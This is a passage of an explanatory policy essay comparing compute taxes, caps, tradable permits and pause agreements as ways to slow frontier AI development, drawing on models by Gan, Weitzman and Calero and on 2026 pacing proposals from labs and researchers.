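A levy could follow American labs abroad in a similar way. A foreign cloud company that wanted American chips would have to report how much computing it rented to American labs and collect the levy from them. A customer might try to avoid the levy by renting through a shell company or dividing its rentals among several providers. That would be harder for a frontier lab than for a small firm, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips at once.

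### How far behind are Chinese labs?

Even if American labs could not escape the levy, Chinese labs might overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months.

If the Chinese labs continued at the same pace, a 20 percent levy that delayed American labs by 0.9 to 1.6 months would use up a fifth or more of a four-month lead. A 100 percent levy that delayed American labs by 3.3 to 6 months would use up most or all of it.

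But the Chinese labs would probably slow down too. They train their models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates, by judgment rather than measurement, that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. It adds that a slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security, so China could steal less from them.

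Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a six-month lead can take a year to close. A follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap shrinks. Imagine a gap of 100 points. In the first month after the leader stops, the follower gains about 3.4 points from its own research and 13.2 by learning from the leader. At that speed it would catch up in six months. When the gap is down to 50 points, though, learning adds only 6.6 a month. With these two sources of progress,

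catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning, and u is the initial ratio of the follower's learning to its own research. With δ = 0.132 and u = 13.2/3.4, the follower needs 12 months. If the real lead is only four months and u is the same, the follower needs about eight months.

In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, China would overtake the United States only if the levy exceeded about 5,700 percent, assuming an elasticity of −1. A levy that high would cut the share of US computing used to make models more capable from 50 percent at full speed to 0.86 percent, the minimum needed to keep the lead. This result depends on the assumption that China has little research capacity of its own, which Gan sets at what 1.7 percent of US computing would provide. If China relied less on learning from the United States,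 a much smaller levy would let it overtake.

One country can also slow down too much. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader devotes a constant share of its computing to research and keeps its safety spending unchanged, the best share is 2.5 percent, which lowers the probability to 57 percent. At a share of 0.85 percent, the probability is 72 percent, because the follower spends a long time developing dangerous systems of its own. These figures assume that the danger ends when either country reaches the most advanced stage. If the follower continues its risky development afterward, the 2.5 percent share reduces the probability only from 99 to 83 percent. The starting probabilities come from one pessimistic scenario, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

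### Could two countries slow down together?

Gan also asks whether the United States and China could agree to pause. Each would stop making its models more capable but continue safety research, and inspectors would look for secret work. In the scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the probability of a catastrophe to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, whereas a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would fall behind. A joint pause of 24 months would lower the probability to 7 percent, though it would still be 79 percent if the danger continued until both countries had finished.

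Each country would be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units: 2.5 for a country if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. A country that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, p, is high enough that

2.5 = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This gives p = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to detect cheating before the cheater catches up.

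That deadline gets shorter during the pause. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret program that starts later has more computing and makes faster progress. At the start, a cheating follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. To keep the same chance of detection in less time, the countries have to pay for more frequent inspections:

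| Months into the pause | Time to detect a cheating follower | Cost of monitoring to each country | Gain from the agreement, before monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The agreement is worth the cost of monitoring for at most 18.9 months, after which the countries would do better to let it end. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from beginning. If the countries also commit to equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the limit rises to 25.5 months. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

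An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with equal computing. If the follower had as much computing as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries could not afford enough monitoring even at the start. Halving the cost of inspections would make such an agreement possible. China's progress in making its own chips therefore matters to an agreement as well as to a race.

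These dates all depend on values Gan chose for illustration. Gan also tries the scenario's own risk values, which are much higher. Racing is then so dangerous that, at the start of the pause, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than begin a race, so its threat to respond is not credible. After about six months, safety research makes the threat credible, and the agreement can last only from then until month 10.4.

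Gan's agreement is a pause rather than a tax, and a shared levy would add another way to cheat, because a government could charge its labs the agreed amount and return the money as a subsidy. Inspectors would then have to examine public spending as well as data centers. But a levy on new chips could also support a pause. The time available to detect cheating shrinks as the stock of chips grows. In Gan's model, that time falls from 18.9 to 10.9 months if computing doubles every three months instead of every six, so slower growth should extend it. A levy could keep growth slow only if both countries kept raising it.

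## When would a limit on computing work better than a tax?

A government that wants computing to grow slowly could also limit it directly. A tax fixes the price of each extra unit and lets labs decide how much to use, while a limit fixes the amount, whatever it costs labs to comply. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, is the standard comparison of the two methods.

### Weitzman's formula

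If a government knew exactly how much labs and their customers would lose when labs used less computing, and how much harm that would prevent, the choice between a tax and a limit wouldn't matter, because the right tax and the right limit would lead to the same amount of computing. The two differ only when the government has to decide before it knows those losses.

Labs give up their least valuable work first, so each further unit given up costs more than the last. Each further unit also prevents less harm than the last, if the danger grows faster as computing increases. In simplified notation, Weitzman found that

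advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − b)/(2c²)

- c is how much the cost of giving up one more unit rises with each unit given up.
- b is how much the benefit of giving up one more unit falls with each unit given up.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of one more unit, meaning the average of the squared error.

The limit does better than the tax if b is greater than c, and worse if b is less than c. If errors about the benefit are unrelated to errors about the cost, they make both policies equally wrong and so do not appear in the formula.

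Suppose labs would together use 100 units of R&D compute next year, where a unit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Giving up the first unit costs almost nothing, and each further unit costs $0.2 million more than the one before, so c is 0.2. At 60 units, giving up one more would cost $8 million and prevent $8 million of harm. The government can impose either a limit of 60 units or a tax of $8 million per unit, which is 80 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

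But each unit turns out to be worth either $2 million more or $2 million less to the labs than the government expected, with equal probability, so σ² is 4.

| Units of R&D compute used | If computing is worth more than expected | If it is worth less |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 110 | 90 |
| Tax of $8 million per unit | 70 | 50 |
| Limit of 60 units | 60 | 60 |
| Best amount if harm rises slowly (b = 0.1) | 66.7 | 53.3 |
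| Best amount if harm rises fast (b = 0.6) | 62.5 | 57.5 |

A limit works better when harm rises fast. It then comes closer to the best amount and is worth $20 million more than the tax on average, whereas the tax comes closer and is worth $5 million more when harm rises slowly. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring too few planes, so it is better to order the number needed.

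Weitzman also shows that limits compare better with taxes when the government doesn't know how strongly producers respond to price. This matters for a compute levy because estimates of the elasticity range from −0.65 to −4.4. If labs in the example were equally likely to respond 50% less or 50% more strongly than expected, the limit's advantage would grow from $20 million to $27.5 million in the case where it works better, and the tax's advantage would shrink from $5 million to $3.75 million in the case where the tax does.

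A limit can also be easier to enforce, since small errors in counting matter less than they do for a tax.

### Gradual and sudden harm

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment, while limits suit harms that may arrive suddenly, such as losing control of an AI system.

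The first half of this argument fits the formula well. If each additional displaced worker adds about the same harm, b is close to zero and a tax works better than a limit. But that harm depends on how much businesses use AI, so the tax would have to fall on inference compute rather than R&D compute.

The second half holds only if the government knows roughly where the danger begins. Suppose a catastrophe occurs once labs' computing passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 units. With a limit of 60, the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. With the $8 million tax, it is 75 percent if labs use 70 units and 25 percent if they use 50, which also averages 50 percent. The limit is no safer, and the tax lets labs use more computing when it is worth more.

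If the government knows that the danger begins between 55 and 65 units, a limit of 55 avoids it, while the $8 million tax leads to catastrophe half the time. A tax of $11 million would also be safe, but it would cut computing to 35 units whenever computing was worth less than expected.

Another argument for a limit holds even if nobody knows where the danger begins. Computing might become more valuable because AI systems have started to speed up AI research. Many people who fear losing control of AI would consider that the most dangerous time, yet labs would then be most willing to pay the tax. Weitzman found that limits do better when costs and benefits rise together like this. In the example, if the harm from each unit and its value to the labs rise or fall together by $2 million, 60 units is the best amount in both cases. The limit then beats the tax by $15 million, even if harm rises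 slowly with computing.

This argument is weaker if computing becomes more valuable for an ordinary reason, such as a new group of customers.

### A tax with a limit above it

Calero proposes both a limit and a tax on R&D compute, where he thinks most algorithmic progress happens. He would cap the amount each company can use in a year and charge a progressive tax on use below the cap, exempting small users. He would also cap the size of any single training run.

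He doesn't suggest rates, but a version for one lab might look like this:

| R&D compute in a year | Charge |
|---|---|
| First 5 units | None |
| Next 10 units | $5 million each |
| Next 10 units | $15 million each |
| More than 25 units | Forbidden |
| More than 3 units in one training run | Forbidden |

A lab that used 12 units would owe $35 million, and one that used all 25 would owe $200 million.

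Final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute, according to an estimate Calero cites, so without the cap on single runs, a lab could stop experimenting and put its whole allowance into one enormous run. A large run is also harder to pass off as inference than many small experiments are, so the cap limits the damage if a lab cheats on the other two rules.

A lab could earn a higher annual cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. Safety research would then be commercially valuable to the lab, although regulators would have to judge the lab's evidence.

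Weitzman compares a single price with a single amount only because both are simple, and he notes that a schedule of prices is also possible. In the earlier example with slowly rising harm, the government could charge $2 million for the first unit and raise the charge by $0.1 million with each further unit. The tax rate would match the harm at every level, and labs would choose the best amount whether computing was worth more or less than expected. With several labs the match would be less exact, because each lab's rate would depend on its own computing, while the harm depends on the total.

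To address unemployment, Calero proposes a separate tax on the use of AI, with higher rates for more capable models. He assumes that more capable models replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them, and he would switch to a flat rate if the evidence pointed the other way. He considers this proposal more tentative, partly because companies could avoid a high rate by downloading models and running them themselves.

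### Overhang

Chips and algorithms can keep improving while a restraint is in force, so overhang builds up and progress is fast once the restraint ends.

Calero argues that short pauses can achieve very little. He thinks slowing down is most useful during a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study a danger but not yet advanced enough to cause it. Suppose labs now use 50 units of computing, their computing doubles every six months, and the critical window runs from 100 to 400 units. Without restraint, they enter the window in six months and leave it 12 months later.

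If the government freezes computing at 50 units for six months but labs keep buying chips, they will have 100 units on the day the freeze ends. They will enter the window as early as they would have without the freeze and pass through it just as fast. In practice, Calero expects a pause to set labs back somewhat, but not to lengthen their time in the window.

A limit that starts at 100 units and doubles once a year would lengthen the window from 12 months to 24. By the end, the labs could have 1,600 units of computing but be allowed to use only 400. The larger this gap, the more a lab gains by breaking the rules. Reaching the permitted level also becomes cheaper for other companies and countries, so the government has more of them to watch.

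Restraint that lasted a very long time might reduce the overhang. Chipmakers improve their chips partly by making large numbers of them, so weaker demand could slow that improvement. Calero is unsure how strong this effect would be.

A tax lets labs use some of the overhang as it builds up, because they are willing to pay more as computing becomes more useful. In the earlier example, suppose demand grows until labs would use 200 units without any policy. The $8 million tax still reduces their use by 40 units, to 160. If the government repealed the tax, their computing would rise by 25 percent. Under the fixed limit, they would still be using 60 units, and repeal would let them more than triple that.

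But the same feature weakens the tax, which cut computing by 40 percent at first and now cuts it by only 20 percent. To hold labs at 60 units, the government would have to raise the tax from $8 million to $28 million per unit. A constant percentage tax wouldn't slow the growth either, as the delay formula shows.

Calero would therefore let the government adjust both the tax rates and the caps. It could announce a schedule in advance or have the rules tighten automatically when, for example, scores on capability tests rise too fast. Weitzman suggests that a price set by an agency may be more flexible than an amount set by a legislature, but also more exposed to special interests.

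### Tradable permits

A government that limits total computing has to divide it among the labs. It could give each lab a fixed amount, or it could auction permits and let the labs trade them. If it auctioned 60 permits in the earlier example, they would sell for $10 million each when computing was worth more than expected and $6 million when it was worth less. Total computing would stay at 60 units, and the permits would go to the labs that valued them most.

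A tax also directs computing to the labs that value it most, which is its main advantage over fixed amounts for each lab. Weitzman found that this advantage grows with the number of producers but disappears if their costs always change together. Frontier labs are few and use similar technology, so the advantage is probably small. In the example with five identical labs and fast-rising harm, fixed amounts would beat the tax if the correlation between the labs' cost surprises were above about 0.17, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

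Governments already use tradable permits to limit carbon emissions. Calero thinks they suit AI less well, because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while a FLOP in frontier research may be more dangerous than one at a start-up. Suppose a unit of computing would do $1 million of expected harm at a start-up and $20 million at a frontier lab. If the start-up sells its permit to the lab, total computing stays the same but expected harm rises by $19 million. A flat tax has a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of the weather lab.

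The government could require the frontier lab to buy 20 permits for each unit of computing. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed amounts can be better than trading, even with this weighting, if cuts in one place are not perfect substitutes for cuts in another. When the benefits of the cuts are independent, trading is never the best method.

Letting labs save permits would create another problem. A lab with ten permits a year could hold them for three years and then do a 30-unit training run, so saved permits would build up the overhang that regulators fear. Weitzman makes a more general argument against saving permits in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. He models firms that learn their future costs before the regulator does, and finds that either a fixed price or a fixed amount does better than permits that firms can save and borrow.

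### Can the richest lab buy its way out?

A tax lets any lab that can afford it continue. Suppose three labs each plan a 10-unit training run. The runs would earn them $300 million, $70 million and $60 million before tax, and each lab would owe $80 million in tax. Only the first lab goes ahead, and it now faces less competition.

Economists usually consider it an advantage of taxes that the most valuable activity survives. Calero agrees, except when the labs willing to pay the most are also the most dangerous. This could happen if AI systems do much of the research, since the lab with the best system would gain the most from additional computing.

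Auctioned permits have the same problem. A progressive tax makes the richest lab pay more for each additional unit of computing but doesn't stop it from buying more, which is a good reason to put a cap above the tax. But caps for each company restrain the leader first and let its rivals catch up, which Calero thinks would make some risks worse.

Leading labs can also benefit from how a limit is written. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a slowdown, is currently winning the race. A limit set just above the leader's current level, for example, would barely restrict the leader and might keep others from overtaking it.

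### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several AI companies and researchers proposed ways to slow, or "pace", frontier development. Most of the proposals are limits or conditions rather than taxes.

The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible mechanisms but recommends four other options:

- The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models.
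- It could require labs to spend at least 70 percent of their computing on outside customers, for example, and 25 percent on safety research that they publish.
- It could forbid labs to use AI models in their research until nine months or so after those models finished training.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors estimate each lab's risk.

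If a levy exempted safety research, labs could label ordinary research as safety research. The publication rule in the second option addresses this problem because a lab that did so would have to share the results with its competitors.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how auditors could check such shares. Labs would log every job their chips ran, and with additional safeguards the error could be as low as about 6 percent, even if labs tried to cheat. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's computing. If computing doubles every six months, this cut puts the lab's research computing about ten months behind. At an elasticity of −1, a 230 percent levy on that research would have the same effect.

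Capping research at a fixed share of a lab's computing has the same weakness as a constant levy, because research can still grow as fast as the lab's total computing. The AI Futures Project also expects such a cap to provide most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later. It considers limits on risk better in principle but easier for a government to abuse, because an assessor's judgment is harder to check than a count of chip-hours.

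In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He outlined possible legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and his five principles do not include a tax.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as nobody has specified what counts as a sufficient safeguard.

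OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. A limit on perplexity would apply to the result of training rather than the computing used, so a lab couldn't get around it with a more efficient algorithm. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to a measure of computing for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing.

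Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. It doesn't reflect the later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would push labs to do more of that training instead. A tax or cap on R&D compute would cover every stage, but labs could still make progress by finding better algorithms.
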